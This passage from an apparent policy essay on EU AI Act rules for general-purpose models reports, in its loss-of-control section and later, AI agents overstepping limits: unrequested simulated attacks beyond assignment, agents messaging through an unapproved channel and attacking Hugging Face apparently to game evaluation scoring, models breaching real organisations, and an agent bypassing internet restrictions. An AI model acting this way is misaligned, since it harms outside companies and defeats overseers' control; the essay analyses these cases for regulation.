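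Cyber offence has more observed evidence behind it than the other three risks, and it is also the closest to what systemic risk means in finance. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* explains, financial regulators already worry about cyberattacks that spread through shared suppliers, and a company that thousands of developers depend on is such a supplier. But as of October 2026, there is no public record of an AI-driven attack that shut down a region's power, hospitals or payments. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own framework. That rating is a developer's judgement about what the model could do, and a company may have commercial reasons to overstate or understate such abilities.

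### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most of the public evidence concerns biology, where tests of knowledge have given more alarming results than tests of practical skill. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists correctly answered 22.1 per cent of questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. That year Anthropic and OpenAI began to apply stronger biological safeguards to some of their models. They called this a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

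Hong and colleagues then tested novices directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

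The result is evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With numbers this small, a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which would have almost doubled the success rate. The participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was significant either.

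A trial of novices also provides little evidence about experts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. No randomised laboratory trial with a 2026 model appears to have been published, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the gap between knowledge and practical ability has narrowed since mid-2025.

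Models' knowledge has therefore been measured and is no longer a matter of speculation. It is unproven that models give novices practical help, and the evidence that they help trained groups comes mainly from developers' own assessments. There is no public record of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack that depended on a general-purpose model. This is somewhat reassuring, but such attacks were very rare before AI too, so a few years without one would be likely even if the risk had risen.

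### Harmful manipulation

Researchers can study persuasion more safely than weapons, so the independent evidence on persuasion is better. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models talk to almost 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues, and measured how far people's opinions shifted. The models could change people's opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

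*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a later preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because people had to act on what they had heard. The researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, so a developer's marketing is not an obvious explanation for the result. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, so the result may not carry over to voters at home, who can end the conversation whenever they like.

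Covert campaigns have used these tools since at least 2024, when OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five influence operations that used its models. It found that none of them had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models. This is again a developer's own account, and it covers only the operations that OpenAI detected.

It is unusually difficult to establish whether manipulation has caused harm at the scale of society. An election result has many causes, and a small shift in opinion across millions of people would leave little trace. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes one approach, from a Commission study of disinformation about the war in Ukraine. The study considered both how dangerous a piece of content was and how many people saw it. A mild falsehood needed a very large audience to count as a systemic risk, while an incitement to violence needed a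 far smaller one. This method is harder to apply to private conversations with a model, because nobody outside the company sees them except the user.

Raman and colleagues thought in early 2025 that AI-generated misinformation was already undermining social trust, though "(arguably) not yet at an intolerable level". AI has been shown to persuade people, but no one has shown that it has decisively affected a national election or public trust. If such an effect occurs, researchers may have to infer it from indirect evidence.

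### Loss of control

Self-replication, in which an AI model copies itself, was the danger in the 2023 debate that critics could most fairly call philosophical. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* used it as its example of a hypothetical risk that nobody had observed. The UK AI Security Institute later reported that leading models' success rate on its tests of the skills needed for self-replication had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks in controlled conditions, and they did not measure whether models would copy themselves without being told to.

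A test from September 2026 addresses that second question more directly. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported the Institute's findings on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3 per cent. The attacks were simulated, and customers don't use the model without its safeguards, but the newer and more capable model went beyond its instructions more than four times as often.

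The Hugging Face attack belongs under this heading as much as under cyber offence, because no person had chosen the company as a target. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. This looks more like cheating on a test than a bid for power, but a large group of agents still acted together against a real company to pursue an aim that their developer had not set.

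Other cases are less clear. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations since April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, so human error explains part of what happened. A model told to attack a practice target may attack a real one by mistake. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

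How much of this counts as loss of control depends on the word "reliably" in the Code's definition. OpenAI did not reliably direct its agents in July, and for several days it did not know what they had done, but it could still shut them down once it found out. Agents that exceed their authority on real systems were hypothetical in 2023 and have since been documented. No one has yet observed a model that people try to stop and cannot. All these incidents happened while companies were testing or training models, which is a difficulty for a law about products on the market.

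### Whether these models were above the thresholds

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that were probably trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers have not published exact totals, but GPT-4o, the weakest model in the network test, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter named o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models subject to the systemic-risk duties. The leading models of 2026 are more capable still.

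Some of the models that breached real organisations may have been below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, if Sam McCandlish is right that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that. He did not say which models he meant, so this is only a possibility.

The dangerous models were above 10^25, but this supports the threshold only modestly because researchers mostly choose the strongest models for such tests. Showing that the danger starts near that figure would require evidence from weaker models tested in the same way. The network test suggests that, at least for cyber offence, the danger starts well above the threshold. GPT-4o and Mythos Preview were very likely both above it, but GPT-4o completed fewer than 2 steps on average while Mythos Preview completed 22, partly because it had a larger token budget.

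A training-compute threshold is less well suited to the risk of manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive, while increasing model size had a smaller effect. A campaign could apply such training to a small open model at little cost.

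Biological models trained with less computation than the European compute threshold have already been used to design working viruses. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo, a family of models trained on genetic sequences, to design 16 viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are harmless to people, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Training the largest Evo model took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold.

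## Whether rules should apply to models or to products

Even if the most capable models are dangerous, legislators could put legal duties on the companies that turn models into products, as Mensch wanted, rather than on the companies that train them. There would then be little need for a compute threshold, because a rule about medical chatbots applies to every medical chatbot, however much compute was used to train its model.

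### The case for regulating products

The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Suppose a model gets one answer in 200 wrong. An advertising agency that uses it to draft slogans will hardly notice the errors. A hospital that uses it to check 1,000 prescriptions a day, with nobody reviewing the answers, will get about five wrong answers a day. A regulator could not determine which of these products is safe by testing the model alone, because safety depends on the task and on the filters and human checks that the product's maker adds.

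In an October position paper for European legislators, Google (2023) also argued that safety and the effect on fundamental rights depend on how a particular application uses the model. Google preferred the Council's approach of regulating systems by their use, and warned that thresholds might be poor measures of risk in such a young field. It had an interest in lighter duties on models, but as a seller of applications it would still have faced some regulation.

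In an interview with the investment firm Redpoint, Mensch argued that regulators should make application makers show that their products work correctly and safely. According to TubeGraph's summary, he said this would put "second order pressure" on model makers. A bank that has to answer for its chatbot will not buy a model it cannot control, so model makers would compete to supply controllable ones. No official would have to decide which abilities are dangerous. Mensch said that Mistral could manage model evaluations, which it already ran, but that such evaluations could not certify a product. He thought the real unsolved problem was how to verify software whose answers vary from one run to the next.

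This pressure should work well where the application maker can compare models and switch suppliers, and stands to lose money when something goes wrong, but it works badly where the harm falls on someone outside the sale. A criminal who wants help with an attack prefers a model with fewer controls, and the company under attack has no say in which model the criminal uses.

### How a general model fits EU product law

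EU product law starts from a product's intended purpose. The manufacturer of an infusion pump, for example, states that the pump delivers a drug to a patient at a set rate, then checks it against the legal safety requirements, usually by following a technical standard. This procedure is called conformity assessment. An independent body must also check riskier products. If the pump passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and may sell it throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities inspect products on sale and can order a correction or a recall.

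The AI Act applies the same steps to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It defines their intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions and sales material, including "the specific context and conditions of use". Detailed standards are harder to write for AI than for pumps because the technology changes quickly. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) argued that the standards would need to balance legal clarity with flexibility.

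The provider of a general-purpose model cannot name a single purpose for it, so nobody can set a pass mark. A pump that delivers 12 millilitres instead of 10 has failed, but there is no comparable test for a model that can write poems, translate contracts and look for security holes. Legislators could leave such models out of the law or write separate rules for them, and the lack of a single purpose does not settle which is better. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act left them out, an omission that Verfassungsblog (2023) says "haunted" the final negotiations. The finished Act has a separate chapter for models and does not require them to carry a CE mark.

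### What the engine and C analogies leave out

Mensch's comparison with engines helps his case less than it seems to, because legislators do regulate engines. The EU limits exhaust emissions from engines in diggers, tractors and other non-road machinery, and manufacturers need approval for each engine type before they sell it. Aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from aircraft. The EU's ordinary machinery rules class a drive system as "partly completed machinery", which cannot perform a specific application by itself, but its maker must still document it, supply assembly instructions and declare which requirements it meets. Those duties resemble the basic documentation duties that the AI Act puts on all providers of general-purpose models.

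Engines need their own rules where the engine largely determines the harm. A dirty diesel engine pollutes in any digger, and an airline cannot make up for a turbine that breaks apart. By the same reasoning, rules on models are suitable for controlling whether a model helps with a weapon, while the accuracy of its medical advice depends more on the product. But engine inspectors can measure grams of pollutant per kilowatt-hour in a standard test, and model evaluators have no measure as stable. This supports Mensch's doubts about how officials would apply rules to models, but not his claim that components without a fixed use lie outside regulation.

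His comparison with the C language was more precise. In the post that Willison recorded, he described a language model as a more abstract way of programming a computer, and said that society deals with malware by banning it and strengthening networks. The comparison leaves out how much of the work the tool does. A C compiler translates a program that somebody has already written, so it is of little use to a person who cannot program. A model can supply some of the missing skill. When it runs as an agent, it can also take many of the steps itself, such as looking for a weakness in a company's network and trying another route when the first one fails. This difference was modest in practice in 2023, but by 2026 models had completed a simulated 32-step network attack and broken into real companies.

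A developer can also train a model to refuse requests for malware, whereas the designers of C cannot prevent people from writing malware in it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse and block users. These controls are imperfect, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. Mistral had released its first model openly, so Mensch's comparison fitted his own company's product better than OpenAI's.

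People have also compared general models to hammers, since nothing in a hammer's design stops its owner from hurting someone. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute agreed that people contribute to any such harm, but replied that limiting how companies develop and distribute a technology can make it less destructive, whatever its users intend.

C also shows why a fault in a shared tool matters. The language lets a program read and write memory it should not access, which has caused security holes in many programs. Programmers fixed these one at a time for decades, and in 2024 the White House urged developers to move to languages that prevent the mistake. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 puts security duties on makers of software, including components they sell separately, but does not regulate programming languages themselves.

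### Who can fix a fault most cheaply

Philipp Hacker makes the economic version of this point in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). He argues that it is better to fix an error once in the model than a thousand times in deployment. In law and economics, many scholars think the duty to prevent a harm should fall on the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider.

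Suppose a model leaks private data when users phrase a request in a certain way. Its developer could fix the model for 2 million euros, or each company that builds on it could add a filter for 10,000 euros. If 1,000 companies use the model, the filters cost 10 million euros in total, five times as much as the fix. With fewer than 200 companies, the filters would be cheaper. Treating a filter as equally effective is generous, because a company that adds one may not know what causes the leak.

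Hacker also cited an estimate that compliance would cost about 1 per cent of total development costs for a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. He therefore thought smaller European companies such as Mistral could afford basic safety work. The estimate predates the final duties and does not measure how much harm that work would prevent.

Application makers may also be unable to find a fault in the model. A company that uses a model over the internet can see its answers but not its training data or parameters. The Future of Life Institute argued that such companies cannot ensure cybersecurity or predictability by changing only the application, and that biased training data would produce discriminatory results whatever they did. It also argued that models are products, since OpenAI charges customers for access to them.

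The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposed moving much of the burden to model developers. The institute, a British research body, wanted independent assessors to check foundation models before release and developers to prove that their models were safe and complied with the law. Developers would then release models in stages and through controlled access. The final Act is milder because it does not require an outside assessor's approval before release.

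The least-cost principle does not always make the model's developer responsible. If a hospital connects a sound model to an outdated list of drug doses, the hospital or its supplier can fix the problem far more cheaply, and upstream testers cannot foresee every such combination. But the supplier may be hard to identify. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* gives the example of a travel website that adds another company's AI application to its service, and asks which of the two is the deployer, the party the Act holds responsible for using the system. There may be several layers of such companies.

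Zach Meyers, Daniel Schnurr and Pierre Larouche develop this objection in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. They argue that the Act is designed for a simple chain from model provider to system provider to deployer. In practice, a product may combine several models, some trained on other models' outputs, and its maker may get them from cloud platforms, which the Act barely addresses. They also think that training compute may soon become a poor measure of risk, and that an agent's risks depend largely on how someone deploys it. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms, were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though CERRE says that they bear no responsibility for the paper.

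Meyers and colleagues would still place duties on model makers. To avoid duplicated work, they would keep one company mainly responsible before release. After release, they would require everyone in the chain to share the information that others need to deal with an incident. They point out that under the present rules, a provider whose model is below the systemic-risk class has no duty to monitor it after release or to report serious incidents. If one company discovered a fault shared by fifty ordinary products built on such a model, nobody would be obliged to tell the companies behind the other forty-nine.

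Their complaint that rules about a particular technology become outdated is partly justified, and *LLMs Meet the AI Act* warns that lawmakers may have to revise the law too often. But rules about products can become outdated just as quickly. The purpose-based draft of April 2021 had no adequate rules for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. In *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for rules on general-purpose models, replies that the European institutions noticed the change and added those rules before they finished the Act. His example shows that lawmakers can adapt a draft during negotiations, which is easier than amending a law already in force.

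### Grave harm from a small system

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that a system can do great damage with very little computation. During the 2000s and 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors and demanded back their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. Many fell into debt and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

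From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which claims its staff should check. The model gave each claim a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff examined the claims with the highest scores, but the system did not show them the reasons for a score. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using nationality in this way was discriminatory, and fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021 for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

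The model's training compute is not public, but a generous guess is enough to compare it with the thresholds. If it had 1,000 parameters and its developers ran a million records through it 1,000 times, the usual approximation gives:

6 × 1,000 × 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 6 × 10^12 operations

That is less than a trillionth of the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a model would also cover almost all statistical software.

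Mensch's principle that regulators should look at use works better here. The AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, whatever their size. But even requiring a well-tested product would have prevented only part of the harm. Officials, not the model, decided that a family with a small error in its paperwork should repay everything, under a harsh reading of the law that the courts upheld for years. A ban on using nationality would have made the selection of families fairer, but those selected would still have faced the same repayment demands.

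The scandal is therefore good evidence that a compute threshold cannot be the only rule for AI. But it does not show that a threshold is useless for models that might help with a cyberattack, which is a different kind of risk.

### Newsom's veto in California

Governor Gavin Newsom raised similar concerns when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely and undergo yearly outside audits. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

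In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

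The objection about size implies that the bill covered too few models, while the objection about context implies that it covered too many uses. Rules on high-risk uses would answer the objection about context but not fully answer the one about size, because a small model that helps someone make a weapon may never be part of a product in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise on the most capable models, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It kept the 10^26 threshold but required mostly disclosure, and it dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits and the ban on release. Newsom could apparently accept a size threshold once crossing it led to lighter duties. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which regulates a use. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts,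 regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Like Europe, California ended up with separate rules for models and for products.

### Harm before anyone sells the model

Product law takes effect when a company sells a product or puts it to its intended use. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened before either point, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Hugging Face had not bought the software that attacked it, and an inspector would have had no product on sale to recall.

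The AI Act may have the same gap. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that it generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. Lawmakers moved away from product law's reliance on intended purpose when they chose to regulate models, but they kept its assumption that danger begins when something enters the market.

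Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds a way to bring many internal models under the Act. Matteo Pistillo works for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. His argument has three steps:

- A company that uses its own AI system in the EU for its intended purpose "puts it into service", even if it never sells the system.
- To do useful work, an internal model usually has to be part of such a system, with access to tools and data.
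- Recital 97 of the Act says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

On this reading, a model that writes code for a developer's European staff could be covered without being released. But the same recital exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could also keep the model and its users outside Europe, which would weaken the first step. Pistillo suggests the Act might apply even then if people in the EU use the model's output.

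Pistillo also has to deal with an exemption for AI developed and used solely for scientific research. He reads it narrowly, by comparison with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on a product. On his reading, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault would be exempt, but a model that helps to build the company's next product would not. He admits that the distinction is blurred, since a scientific finding about one model may soon be used to improve another.

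His argument works better for a model that a company already uses as a tool than for one still in testing, and OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, the Act describes these as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that description well.

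The Commission has not settled the question. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exclusion turned out to be broad. Uuk argued that the Act cannot be read as leaving "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

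The reporting duty may have applied to the July attack. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the attack under the Act. They note that OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. An incident involving only unreleased models would probably be harder to bring under the Act than this one, which also involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

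The Commission's early enforcement has only partly concerned these dangers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the Act's first real test.

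Even if the Act applies to an unreleased model, its market powers are poorly suited to one. The Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, understated these powers when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep models off the European market and can at most impose fines. But withdrawal has no effect on a model that isn't on the market. A strict market test also creates a bad incentive, because a developer whose model proves too dangerous to release might escape the duties by keeping it for its own staff.

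California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but its reporting rules are weaker. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California shares with New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions, so the law may not have required a report even though an unreleased model had attacked another company.

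### Where the two approaches compete

Rules on products and rules on models mostly deal with different harms, as these examples show.

| Harm | Rules on products and uses | Rules on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits system singles out foreign families | Can forbid or correct it | Miss it, because the system is tiny |
| A hospital product gives wrong doses because of an outdated drug list | Can require tests and a recall | Do little, because the model is sound |
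| A criminal uses a released model to attack a company | Do little, because the attacker sells no product | Can require tests and safeguards before release |
| A model escapes during internal testing | Miss it, because nobody has sold anything | Can apply if the law covers unreleased models |
| One flaw in a model recurs in hundreds of products | Can correct each product | Can require one repair in the model |

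They compete directly only over the last kind of harm, where legislators have to decide who should do the work. Hacker's argument supports giving the work to the model's developer if many products share the flaw, and Mensch's supports giving it to the application maker if the flaw matters only in a particular use. A law can follow both arguments if the companies share enough information to find out which kind of flaw they have.

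The AI Act divides supervision in a similar way. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems that a provider builds on its own model, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's chatbot, but a national authority usually supervises another company's product built on the same model. If that product fails, the two regulators may need to share information before either can tell which company was at fault.

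Mensch was right that a model's danger often depends on its use, but rules on use cannot replace rules on models for harms that happen outside any product. Work on one set of rules can still take officials' time and lawmakers' attention away from the other. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, while the Commission is already enforcing the rules for models. Until then, a public authority that runs a benefits system like the Dutch one has to comply with data protection and equality law, but not with the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

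## Whether the law may act on risks that are still uncertain

Legislators have to write rules for the most capable AI models before anyone knows which of those models are dangerous. Product safety law doesn't make officials wait for proof of harm, although Mensch thought in 2023 that the risks from these models, which he called philosophical, had no place in it. Under the EU's general product safety rules, national authorities have had to take account of the precautionary principle since 2001. This is the idea that they may act against a serious danger before scientists have settled whether it is real. It is still unclear how much uncertainty the law can tolerate, and whether the answer is the same for a reporting requirement as for a ban.

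### Four meanings of "speculative"

People who call an AI risk speculative may mean that it has never happened, that nobody can give it a reliable probability, that experts disagree about how it would come about, or that it depends on a disputed forecast. These objections need different responses, and one can apply to a risk without the others. For instance, a full-scale nuclear war has never happened, but nobody doubts how it would cause harm.

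When a harm has never happened, the clean record is often weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that nine successful launches preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986, and that this record helped engineers disregard warnings before the tenth. If each launch had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 39 per cent of the time (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39). Legislators can respond by requiring tests for earlier signs of the danger. In 2023 nobody had documented an AI agent exceeding its authority on real computer systems, but by late 2026 there were several documented cases.

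When the probability of a harm is unknown, more tests may not establish it in time. Officials can look for measures whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks across the whole range of credible estimates. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper, Lohn (2026) grants that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, but argues that risk analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty and need not ask experts only for probabilities.

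When people disagree about how AI would cause a harm, researchers should break the proposed path into steps and check each one. A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and seizes the world's resources to do it. Critics reply that a robot this literal-minded would break traffic laws on a simple errand, and its owners would shut it down long before they let it run anything important. Defenders answer that a cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to get away with misbehaving. Researchers can test parts of both claims. In the meantime, duties that help regardless of the path, such as reporting incidents and protecting models from theft, are easier to defend than a safeguard designed for a single scenario.

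Mensch's original objection was that concern about systemic risk relied on a forecast of exponential progress. A legislator can avoid choosing between forecasts by writing a rule that applies only if the predicted models arrive. Compute thresholds already work like this to some extent, because no developer would owe the extra duties if none had ever trained a model above 10^25 operations. According to the law firm Wiggin, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. A conditional rule can work in any of these cases. It is harder for a government to wait until the models arrive before building expertise. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful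 AI, so they have to start before they know whether they will need it.

None of these meanings implies that a concern is unfounded, and neither does "philosophical". In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued, mostly from laboratory results, that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most of those spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Nobody had observed the damage by then, but the chemists had described a mechanism that others could check. Many arguments about AI catastrophe are much less specific, which is a reason to give them less weight, but that doesn't discredit every argument about a harm that has yet to happen.

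### The sceptics' case

Mensch has continued to dismiss the most extreme risks. In April 2024, he described the industry's fascination with artificial general intelligence, AI that does tasks as well as people or better, as "very religious", Fortune (2024) reported. At an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, interviewers asked him about recent warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He called such talk "mostly distraction tactics" and the extreme risks "still science fiction", according to Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He said the real near-term danger was massive influence on how people think and vote, and that the companies with the tools to exert it were the ones talking about extreme risks.

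A warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be correct, so the charge of distraction is not evidence against the risk. The charge also comes from a competitor. The danger that Mensch does take seriously is also speculative in one sense, since no one has shown that AI has decided a national election. He evidently thinks governments should worry about this before it happens.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that the published probabilities of human extinction from AI are little more than guesses, though they do not claim that the risk is zero, and that a government owes people a better justification for restricting their freedom. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and all three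 fail for the risk of extinction from AI.

Estimates of risk are usually based on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and might be out by 20 per cent depending on which records it uses. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but would describe present technology, not the future technology people fear.

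A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation without having observed one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how often each size occurs. They can also use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. For AI, the outcome depends on technical progress and government behaviour, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

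The remaining evidence is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other about extinction risks, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, at most a hundredth of the 12 per cent at the top of the experts' middle range.

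Narayanan and Kapoor show why governments can't rely on forecasters' records to decide whom to trust about rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, the second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. But their forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred, and those differences affect their scores far less than luck does. It would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first was better using the scoring rule that separates them fastest, and about a trillion using another common rule.

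They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

All this is persuasive, but only about probabilities of human extinction. The harms mentioned in the AI Act also include cyberattacks and major accidents, which have happened before and for which there are some records. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, similarly observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument does not extend to laws about the harms of existing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also go further than their premises allow when they write that restricting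 AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, because that is another forecast with no past cases to support it.

They say that whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify it, so people in favour of restrictions must answer the charge of bias first. Placing the burden of proof there is a moral choice as much as an inference. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that AI companies face strong pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to pay the full social cost of the damage their systems cause. If he is right, leaving the decision to developers also imposes a risk of harm on people who have not agreed to it.

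Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk supports modest action. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, they call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is really zero and research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, which depends on events that nobody can yet observe. They class the danger that AI systems will pursue catastrophic aims of their own as speculative, like the asteroid.

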